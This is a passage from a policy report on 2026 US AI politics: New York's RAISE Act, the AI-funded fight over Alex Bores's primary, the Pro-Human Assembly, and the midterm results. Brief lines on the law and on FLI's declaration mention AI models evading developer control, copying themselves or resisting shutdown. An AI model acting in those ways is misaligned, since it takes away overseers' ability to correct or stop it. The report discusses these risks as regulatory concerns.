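| Largest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

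Removing the ban on dangerous releases was the biggest change. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the final law, each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the company for not following it. A company with a weak framework could release a risky model without breaking the law. The fines are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it.

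The final law is stricter than the June text in a few ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from at least 100, and adds the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also regularly summarize the risks from models they use internally and send the summaries to a new state office. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

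### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future promised in November 2025 to campaign against Bores, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the group may have been trying partly to influence the negotiations. But it continued its campaign after she signed. Newsday reported that the group had opposed Bores's original proposal and accepted the version that became law, but still described his views as extreme.

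Defeating Bores would not have given the industry a friendlier member of Congress, because his main rival, Assembly member Micah Lasher, also supported the RAISE Act. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, explained it that way in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores must have looked like an easy target. He was a little-known state legislator in a crowded race and was polling in single digits, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation.

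### The Palantir advertisements and the reply

As Bores expected, the attacks had little to do with AI policy. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $326,000 on a television and online advertisement about his work for Palantir. He sent the group a cease-and-desist letter saying that the advertisement contained false statements, but it did not back down, City & State (2026) reported. Palantir's immigration work made his time there an obvious weakness in a Manhattan Democratic primary. But Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own donors, co-founded Palantir, which helped make him rich.

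Leading the Future also called Bores a tool of Anthropic, and his rivals repeated the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family who was also running, told Bores at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". The accusation became easier to believe once Public First began spending millions to support Bores. Brad Carson of Public First replied that the group had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave it anything.

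People who had made money from each of the two companies were paying for the advertisements, but neither company was officially doing so. Many news reports therefore misled readers by describing the race as a fight between the companies.

Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) called Leading the Future's spending "a credential" and urged Democrats to welcome opposition from concentrated wealth and to support unions in the occupations most exposed to AI. In April he had proposed an "AI dividend" to share the wealth AI creates. In *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), Axios expected more candidates to prepare answers to voters' anxiety about jobs. But Bores was known mainly for wanting to restrain AI companies, and the groups supporting and opposing him cared much more about regulation than about jobs.

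The attacks certainly made Bores better known. Before the vote, Nguyen suggested in *AI tried to bury this politician* that he might be the real winner of the fight. Calvin went further, telling Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the backlash had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". That probably gives the backlash too much credit. A little-known candidate can gain a lot of support by campaigning for months, and Bores also had millions of dollars of advertising in his favour.

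Still, some of that advertising was a response to the attacks. Chris Larsen, who funded You Can Push Back, said he got involved because of "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation". So even if the attacks angered few voters, they helped Bores by angering people who could pay for ads in response.

### How much each side spent

Reports of the spending differ widely, mostly because they cover different groups and dates. Shortly before the vote, Newsday put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $7.6 million. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives a later figure of $8.15 million, based on Federal Election Commission data.

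Estimates of the spending in support of Bores vary much more. Newsday counted more than $6 million from Public First's Democratic arm alone, and more than $10 million from all the groups that Anthropic partly funded. After the vote, West Side Spirit reported $11 million from Public First Action, while NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported about $13 million from the whole Public First network. AInauten's total, which also includes Larsen's group and other smaller ones, is $19.26 million.

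These sums fit together fairly well:

| Outside spending | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8 million |
| Public First, for Bores | $13 million |
| Larsen's group and other smaller ones, for Bores | $6 million |
| Michael Bloomberg's super PAC, for Lasher | $10 million |
| Total | $37 million |

The first two rows add up to about $21 million, which matches the figure given earlier for the two main networks. The first three add up to the $27 million in many headlines. That total leaves out money from Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, who was the only donor to Stand For New York, the super PAC that supported Lasher. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) puts all outside spending at over $40 million, so other groups probably spent money too.

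According to the advertising tracker AdImpact, the race was the second most expensive House primary on record, behind the 2026 primary in Kentucky's 4th district (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*). Gioino calls it the most expensive of the cycle, which seems to be wrong.

AI groups supporting Bores outspent those opposing him by more than two to one. But Lasher benefited from both Leading the Future's attacks and Bloomberg's support, which together came to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19 million spent for Bores. Outside money therefore gave neither leading candidate much of an overall advantage.

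### The result and how people read it

Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to 35% for Bores. Schlossberg got 11%, the public health leader Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump, 6%.

NOTUS treated the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race and a disappointment for Public First. Leading the Future had set out to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the network didn't claim credit. When Axios asked about the result, the network's co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported national rules for AI. Calvin took this to mean the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat. It may also have kept quiet because boasting would have confirmed what Bores had been telling voters about AI money.

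AInauten called the contest a draw, and Kovacevich judged it similarly. Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, but Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of AI regulation. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way", because Lasher was also very good on AI. If so, Public First spent about $13 million on a choice between two candidates it liked. The spending is easier to justify if its aim was to show other legislators that Public First would defend them.

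Local politics offers a simpler explanation. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed Lasher, who had worked for Nadler and been Hochul's director of policy. Bloomberg and the city's comptroller, Mark Levine, also supported him. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) described the result as a victory for the West Side, which Lasher represents in the Assembly, and noted that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had stayed out of the race. Lasher campaigned on housing, the cost of living and making Democrats a tougher opposition to Trump.

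The local explanation is the most convincing, because Lasher would have been a strong favourite even if no AI group had taken part. But the margin was only about four percentage points, so the attacks might have decided the race if they moved slightly more than two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher. The support for Bores could have moved as many voters the other way, and it is impossible to tell from spending totals which effect was larger.

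Lasher's record also makes it hard to treat the result as a vote against AI regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and his name comes directly after Bores's on the bill printed by the New York State Assembly (2025). Co-sponsoring it was not especially risky politically, since LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453* lists more than 40 co-sponsors, including three Republicans. But Lasher also supported a data-centre moratorium, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

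People who wanted stricter rules on AI could therefore vote for either of the leading candidates. Many voters probably cared more about other issues. Rogelberg cites a national survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

### Whether the campaign deterred other legislators

Bores warned that the spending would discourage other legislators from trying to regulate AI. One primary cannot show whether it did, because election results don't show whether legislators quietly dropped bills.

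The race might well frighten some state legislators. Bores lost, and he needed about $19 million of outside help to come close. Most state legislators could not count on nearly that much if the industry attacked them. The Information reported after the primary that Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill and was also running for Congress, had only $1 million in support from AI super PACs. Kovacevich thought another battle on the scale of the Manhattan race was unlikely, so the next legislator the industry targeted might get much less help.

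Other evidence suggests that the campaign did not frighten everyone. Doug Fiefia, the Republican in Utah who had criticised the ten-year ban on state AI laws, won his primary for the state senate on the same day as Lasher. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he responded by campaigning against AI money. In *New York still needs more AI regulation*, the state senator Gonzalez (2026) writes that New York's legislature passed bills on chatbots and data centres, and urges Hochul to sign them. But these are easier subjects for a politician than the release of frontier models, because voters already worry about children using chatbots and about electricity bills.

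A better test would be to compare the frontier AI bills that legislators introduced before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future threatened Bores, and ask legislators why they had dropped or weakened bills. Even then, it would be hard to separate the group's influence from that of Trump's order against state AI laws, which came a few weeks later. Campaign money can also affect legislation without scaring anyone. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, told WYSU (2026) that this kind of spending helps determine "who is at the table" when legislators write new laws.

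Bores kept working on AI after his defeat. On September 15 he and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had already raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Gioino that he could not match the industry's spending, so the group would work through organisations already active in 11 battleground states and help them agree on a minimum set of demands.

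Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress had done so in the previous week, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. All of them were Democrats, though Bores said he was willing to talk to anyone.

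## The Pro-Human Assembly and the dispute over working with both parties

### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was one of several events that alarmed people in Washington that month. Coxon, who had also worked for OpenAI, said he left partly because AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). Within days the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world on September 14.

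Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that he supported some guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should police safety. He also said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Johnson's two positions are hard to reconcile, because if competition makes it dangerous for a country to slow down alone, it also makes it dangerous for a company to do so, which is the main reason for wanting a law that binds every company.

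Democrats were more receptive. All seven possible presidential candidates who had contacted Bores since June were fellow Democrats, though a Republican seeking advice would probably have contacted someone else.

### What happened at the Assembly

On Tuesday, September 15, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, held an all-day meeting in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). NPR named FLI as the organiser and mentioned no other sponsor, so FLI probably paid for most of the event. It could afford to because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

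The main attraction was that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon would both speak. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed other speakers the day before the event, including Coxon, Bores, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The list also included union leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was to speak about protecting children.

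Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week. The treaty would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Earlier that month, Sanders and Casar had announced a bill with the same two aims. Sanders also told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want strong rules.

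Bannon agreed that the government should restrain the companies but thought Congress would take too long. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. But the next president could cancel such action, and it depended on Trump, who had rejected the idea of a slowdown two days earlier. Bannon blamed technology companies for Trump's reluctance to regulate, an explanation that lets Trump's supporters demand rules without turning against him. Sanders, by contrast, called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing".

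Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and the rest of the American AI industry before turning to rules at home, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Both men were answering Johnson's objection. Sanders would bind China to the same limits as the United States, which requires Chinese agreement and a way to check for cheating. Bannon's plan was to weaken China so that the United States could slow down safely, and it depends on export controls that smugglers can't easily get round. A president could in theory use access to chips to bargain for a treaty, but not after promising to cut China off completely whatever it did.

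The speakers agreed much more easily on whom to blame, and both Sanders and Bannon attacked the "oligarchs" behind AI. In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), the columnist Robert Reich saw the meeting as a sign that people angry at a rigged economic system had found a new target. He wrote that both parties had until recently avoided criticising the wealthy corporate elites who paid for their campaigns. He also wrote that Sanders and Bannon had demanded "a stop to AI". That overstates Sanders's position, because he asked only for a pause on the most advanced systems.

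The next day, Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI. Meanwhile, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. NPR had expected the vote as early as the day of the Assembly.

### The groups that rely on public pressure

Public First tries to influence politicians through elections, with a super PAC for each party, and Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly lobbies them. Other groups try to make voters care enough that politicians feel they have to act.

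FLI is the oldest and richest of these. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of researchers and executives signed, but no major laboratory paused. In October 2025 FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

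The later statement was more ambitious but politically easier to sign, because it proposed banning superintelligence, which nobody had built, whereas a six-month pause would have immediately cost particular companies money. The later statement also gave the public a say in the decision, which suits populists in both parties.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers to protest outside AI companies and write to politicians. It wants governments to agree on an international pause. ControlAI, based in London, asks the public to contact their representatives and also lobbies legislators in individual briefings. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems by the end of 2025.

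Humans First is aimed at conservatives. It calls itself a grassroots organisation fighting for an "America First AI policy", and its chair, Amy Kremer, was a leading figure in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets had disavowed the group and that critics accused it of being a front aligned with the left. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, who had campaigned for Trump in 2016, disputed this. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy as the group's "Head of Left Coalition". "Grassroots conservative organization" is therefore an incomplete description of the group, though employing someone to work with the left doesn't make its conservative members fake.

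Any group that wants support from both sides faces this problem, because its opponents don't have to show that its demands are wrong if they can persuade one side that it secretly belongs to the other.

### One message about extinction, children, jobs and corporate power

The Assembly's name came from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI published in March 2026 after a private meeting in New Orleans. About 90 church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics, progressive organisers and Trump supporters attended, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Pro human ai declaration fli*, a copy of a report by The Verge. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's document for the meeting, states that FLI wrote the preamble. The published declaration begins with the same words, so the coalition started with text that FLI had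 already written.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, which bring together complaints that different groups had mostly pursued separately:

- Governments should prohibit superintelligence on nearly the same terms as in the October 2025 statement. Powerful systems should have off-switches, and companies should not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human control or resist shutdown.
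- AI companies should get no monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight.
- Companies should test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and should not exploit children's emotional attachment to them.
- Developers should be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

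The declaration has much less about jobs. Its preamble warns of a race to replace people "in most jobs", but only one of the principles mentions work, and it says only that decisions about transforming work should have democratic support. The AFL-CIO's technology institute supported the "spirit" of the principles and published a separate statement insisting that work must be central to any debate about AI. It also warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. It stressed the technology's limitations, whereas FLI worries mainly about AI that would have few of them.

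More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration. They include Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had announced in late 2025 that he would lead a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Signing may be consistent with that plan, because the declaration allows superintelligence once scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But his signature shows that signatories can interpret the declaration very differently.

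FLI used a poll of 1,004 likely voters to show that its message was popular. Some 80% chose having humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% chose fast, lightly regulated development. Protecting children from manipulative AI had 73% support, making companies liable had 72%, and prohibiting superintelligence until someone proved it safe had 69%. The poll used web panels, and many people will always choose "humans in charge" when a question offers it. The poll still suggests that a ban on superintelligence does not put people off, even if they care more about something else.

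The institute also announced Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026)). All five states were due to elect a senator that November, so candidates there had more reason than most to notice what voters were hearing about AI.

Safety advocates had often avoided ordinary complaints about AI because they feared that legislators would deal with those and forget about extinction. Transformer argues that such complaints could be the way to get extinction onto the agenda. McCoy made the same point, saying that people's immediate worries do not "mean that they don’t believe in Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also questions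 the habit of leading with catastrophe.

### The case for keeping both parties

Some safety advocates think the movement should be much more careful not to look partisan. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares an advocate who comments on housing or immigration to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform. People would reasonably doubt that the asteroid was real. Advocates can't avoid politics altogether, since they want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies, but on this view every unrelated opinion they share makes them less credible to people who disagree with it.

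The essay's main example is climate change, which became partisan even though its campaigners also had a universal message about protecting the planet for future generations. The essay gives two reasons. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing cause, and the left already liked the proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists then made the issue more partisan by taking positions on many other subjects. AI safety advocates also want regulation and treaties, so a universal message won't be enough to keep their issue from becoming partisan. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations stay formally nonpartisan and look for champions in both parties.

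The comparison is useful but not exact. Fossil fuel production matters most to states that mainly elect Republicans, so the industry naturally aligned with that party. The AI industry is concentrated in Democratic cities, and its super PACs support candidates in both parties. A commenter on the essay also objected that many right-wing movements have some environmental aims, and thought AI safety might divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. That division fits the disagreement between Bannon and Sanders over China rather well.

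A more practical argument for working with both parties is that, as Leicht points out, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone. Democrats passed their 2022 climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes by putting it in a budget bill. But the Byrd Rule, which had caused trouble for the ban on state AI laws, would keep most safety requirements out of such a bill. Trump can also veto anything Congress passes until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses.

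A law that one party passes alone may not last, either. Republicans cut back many of the climate law's tax credits in 2025, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the ban. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed without Republican votes in 2010, did survive a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017, but repeal would have cut off health insurance for millions of people. Nobody can identify the people a rule on frontier AI has saved from a catastrophe, so such a rule might have fewer defenders.

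Some conservatives have argued that Republicans are the better allies. After the 2024 election, Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Trump and his party were "far better positioned" than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Since then, the administration has fought state safety laws and Trump has dismissed the September warnings, but the administration has also done more to control the release of frontier models than any previous one.

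Whether to work with both parties depends heavily on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Anyone who expects it before 2029 has to persuade at least some Republicans, whatever they think of the party, while people who expect it later can help Democrats win first. Coxon's warning was about the end of the decade, which would leave a Democratic president elected in 2028 very little time to pass anything.

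### The case for relying on Democrats

Other advocates think that courting both parties wastes time on people who will never agree to strong rules. One participant in the same commenters' debate wrote that the left already wanted to suppress AI through regulation, while the right had nothing comparable, because its talk of beating China mostly encourages a race. The same person blamed dislike of the left for leading many safety-minded people to join AI companies, where they helped build the technology.

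Other supporters of a Democratic strategy focus on the party's needs. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that in 2024 many voters saw no coherent vision for the future in the party. It says Republicans are protecting AI companies and urges Democrats to offer clear expectations for safety, legal liability and preparation for economic disruption. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi before the Assembly that she hoped Democrats would promise to make safety as important as innovation. She thought the promise could help them win, and that they would then "have to do something about it".

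This points to a weakness in the bipartisan approach. A few sympathetic members of each party can support a bill for years without their leaders scheduling a vote, whereas a party that has campaigned on an issue will disappoint its voters if it does nothing. One party can also act alone in states it controls, and a strict law in a large state can affect the whole country. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act show that Democratic control does not guarantee strong rules.

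Trying to be moderate has not always protected safety advocates from partisan attack. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht noted that David Sacks kept denouncing them even though critics who worried about jobs and present harms were more hostile to the technology. Leicht called the safety advocates "perhaps the least left-aligned" of the groups Sacks might have attacked. The movement gains less from staying neutral if opponents will call it left-wing whatever it does.

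The usual reply is that the left may not be a reliable ally, because much of it does not believe that AI is powerful. In replies to commenters on the "second cause" essay, its author said the left's real view was closer to "AI is a scam" and named Republicans who were worried about AI, including Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis. Kagan-Kans quoted Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as writing that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussions about humanity's long-term future. This objection was stronger in February 2026, when Kagan-Kans's article came out, than in September. By then Sanders, Casar and Warren, who all sit in Congress, had backed a pause, though left-wing writers may still be sceptical.

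Representative Lori Trahan, who proposed the June compromise on state laws with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has tried both approaches. After the midterms, she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. But because Trump can veto bills, Democrats cannot deliver them sooner without Republican help.

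### Whether populist anger would produce the right rules

A coalition can also pass laws that do little about catastrophic risk, a problem Leicht has worried about for longer than most. In September 2025, a year before the Assembly, he published "Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, warning that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". The following March, he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

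His best example is the response to the bill that Trahan and Obernolte proposed. According to Leicht, the draft would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce and strengthened the government's centre for testing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements, one of which showed a candlelight vigil for dead children, linked overriding state laws to murders and school shootings and did not discuss what the bill would do for safety.

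Leicht thinks the safety groups trapped themselves by fighting the ban on state AI laws alongside unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models. Before the Assembly, Megan Garcia confirmed part of this when she told Curi that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-delayed bill to protect children on social media. Her position is reasonable from her point of view, since the people who want the trade are not the ones whose children the state laws protect.

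The safety groups had a reasonable case too. They expected public concern to grow and states to keep passing laws, which would force Congress to offer them a better deal later. Leicht himself doubted that the bill would have passed even with their support. But waiting has a downside if models improve quickly, and politicians who saw Trahan attacked for offering a compromise may not offer one themselves.

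The members of the coalition also mean different things by safety. Weingarten's example of the solutions she wanted was an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data and gives teachers more information about how the technology works. That agreement may be good, but it would do nothing to stop a dangerous model. Jasmine Sun, a technology writer, argues in *AI populism's warning shots* that from now on, most people who regulate or protest against AI will care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims.

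The Assembly is some evidence against this worry. Sanders, the country's best-known left-wing populist, demanded a ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. Populist anger can therefore produce demands about catastrophic risk, but those demands may not survive bargaining in Congress. A limit on electricity bills is more likely to become law than a ban on superintelligence because it has immediate beneficiaries and fewer powerful opponents.

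Safety advocates would find it easier to defend their part of a deal if they agreed on what that part should be. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute between those who want developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. Populists could support a halt, but they could hardly support keeping one AI company ahead of the others, which would look to them like another favour to the oligarchs.

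Leicht proposes many more safety groups, each with its own donors and its own way of talking to a particular kind of politician. A group that treats AI as a matter of national security might persuade Republicans who would never listen to a union leader. Leicht accepts that these groups would sometimes fight one another, but thinks that would be healthier than relying entirely on one plan. He also acknowledges the opposing argument, that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and need the support of unions, child-safety groups and the public to win. On that view, a dozen small groups would only make it easier for the industry to find one willing to accept weak rules.

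Others would rather join the populists than avoid them. *A political movement will save us from extinction*, by the founder of the group Sapiens First, argues that safety advocates should try to use the populist movement because it will exist whether or not they like it. The essay cites the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as a law that a conservative president passed because of a popular movement. Lyndon Johnson was not a conservative, but the example is still a good one. The civil rights movement forced Congress to confront the issue, and the act passed because Republican senators joined northern Democrats to end a filibuster by southern Democrats.

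## The November 2026 elections

The AI campaign groups faced their first general election on November 3, 2026, seven weeks after the Pro-Human Assembly. Democrats won so widely that it is hard to tell how much the groups, or AI itself, affected the results.

### The scale of the Democratic victory

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last of these results came from Minnesota's 1st district, where the Democrat, Jake Johnson, won a recount by 317 votes out of more than 325,000. The two remaining seats, both in Louisiana, were scheduled for runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

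By the morning after the vote, Democrats had gained seven Senate seats and held 54 to the Republicans' 44, with two undecided, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). They won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, where many people had thought they could not win. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the election was by some measures the party's best result since Watergate.

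This was a wave election, with Democrats gaining nearly everywhere, so any single result is weak evidence about local causes. A poll of about 79,500 voters published by ABC News implies that Democrats won the national House vote by roughly 54% to 44%. Voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Democrats would therefore have won many of the races in which AI came up, whatever voters thought about AI.

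### How each network's candidates did

Leading the Future, the industry's network, backed three Republicans in competitive general-election races, and all three lost: Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Gage says these were its only competitive races, but also mentions that Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it supported, won a seat that was not safe. Public First had backed his opponent, so that race was probably competitive too. Hashim thinks only South Carolina was competitive. The network therefore won none of one, none of three or one of four competitive races, depending on which races are counted.

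The network was in trouble before the vote. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network disclosed no new donations from July to September. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors.

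The four Democrats on Gage's list for Public First all won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi had fought the bill. Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill, defeated Gabe Evans, one of the House Republicans who had complained that New York was acting as a national AI regulator. The other two winners were Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania.

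The Republicans Public First backed did much worse. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida all lost. Only Pete Ricketts, a sitting senator from Nebraska, won. Cryptocurrency super PACs had spent almost $13.5 million against his independent opponent, so Public First can't claim much credit. The defeats damaged Public First's strategy, which depends on having allies in both parties.

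Every candidate targeted by the Democratic populist groups lost. Tomorrow Together had six targets: Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, and the House Republicans Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan. Guardrails Alliance started its campaign against candidates with AI industry support less than a month before the election (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Its five targets were Husted, Flint, Buckhout, the Arizona Republican Jay Feely and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

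The table uses Gage's lists and adds Alliance for a Better Future, a smaller pro-AI group that supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. It leaves out safe seats where the industry backed candidates.

| Group | What it did | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Supported | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Supported | None | 3 lost |
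| Public First | Supported | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed | None | 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed | 1 lost | 4 lost |

Husted, Flint and Buckhout each appear twice. Counting each of them once and adding the Republicans who lost to Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks gives 21 Republicans in these races, of whom 20 lost. A candidate's party was enough to predict nearly every result, and support from the AI industry or the safety advocates made almost no difference.

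### South Carolina, Ohio and Texas

Leading the Future's largest general-election spending was on the Senate race in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the Republican incumbent, according to Stan. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, called her "Data Center Darline". Advertisements against Graham presented her as a puppet of Trump who cared more about promoting his data centre than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future then reinforced the nickname by sending some of its money for Graham through Building the Future, a new super PAC set up to promote data centres.

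Graham's defeat is the best example of AI money apparently hurting the candidate it was meant to help. But Andrews's message combined data centres with Trump and high prices, both of which also hurt Republicans in other states. The network may also have spent so much partly because Graham was already at risk of losing, since a Republican senator from South Carolina doesn't normally need $4.8 million of outside help.

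In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45%. Both populist groups had attacked Husted, while the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily to support him. Data centres were a major subject of the campaign. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) uses the race to illustrate how quickly opinion had turned against data centres since September 2025, when a Heatmap poll found the public evenly split, with 44% in favour.

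Brown seems to have gained less ground than other Democrats between 2024 and 2026, so his result is no evidence that data centres won him extra votes. He lost his 2024 Senate race by just under four points, when Republicans won the national House vote by nearly three. By 2026, Democrats led that vote by about ten points, an improvement of almost 13, while Brown's margin had improved by only about nine. Husted's industry money might have held Brown back, and House and Senate races are not strictly comparable.

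In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium on data centres, defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had promoted data centres until September, when he halted their permits. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres.

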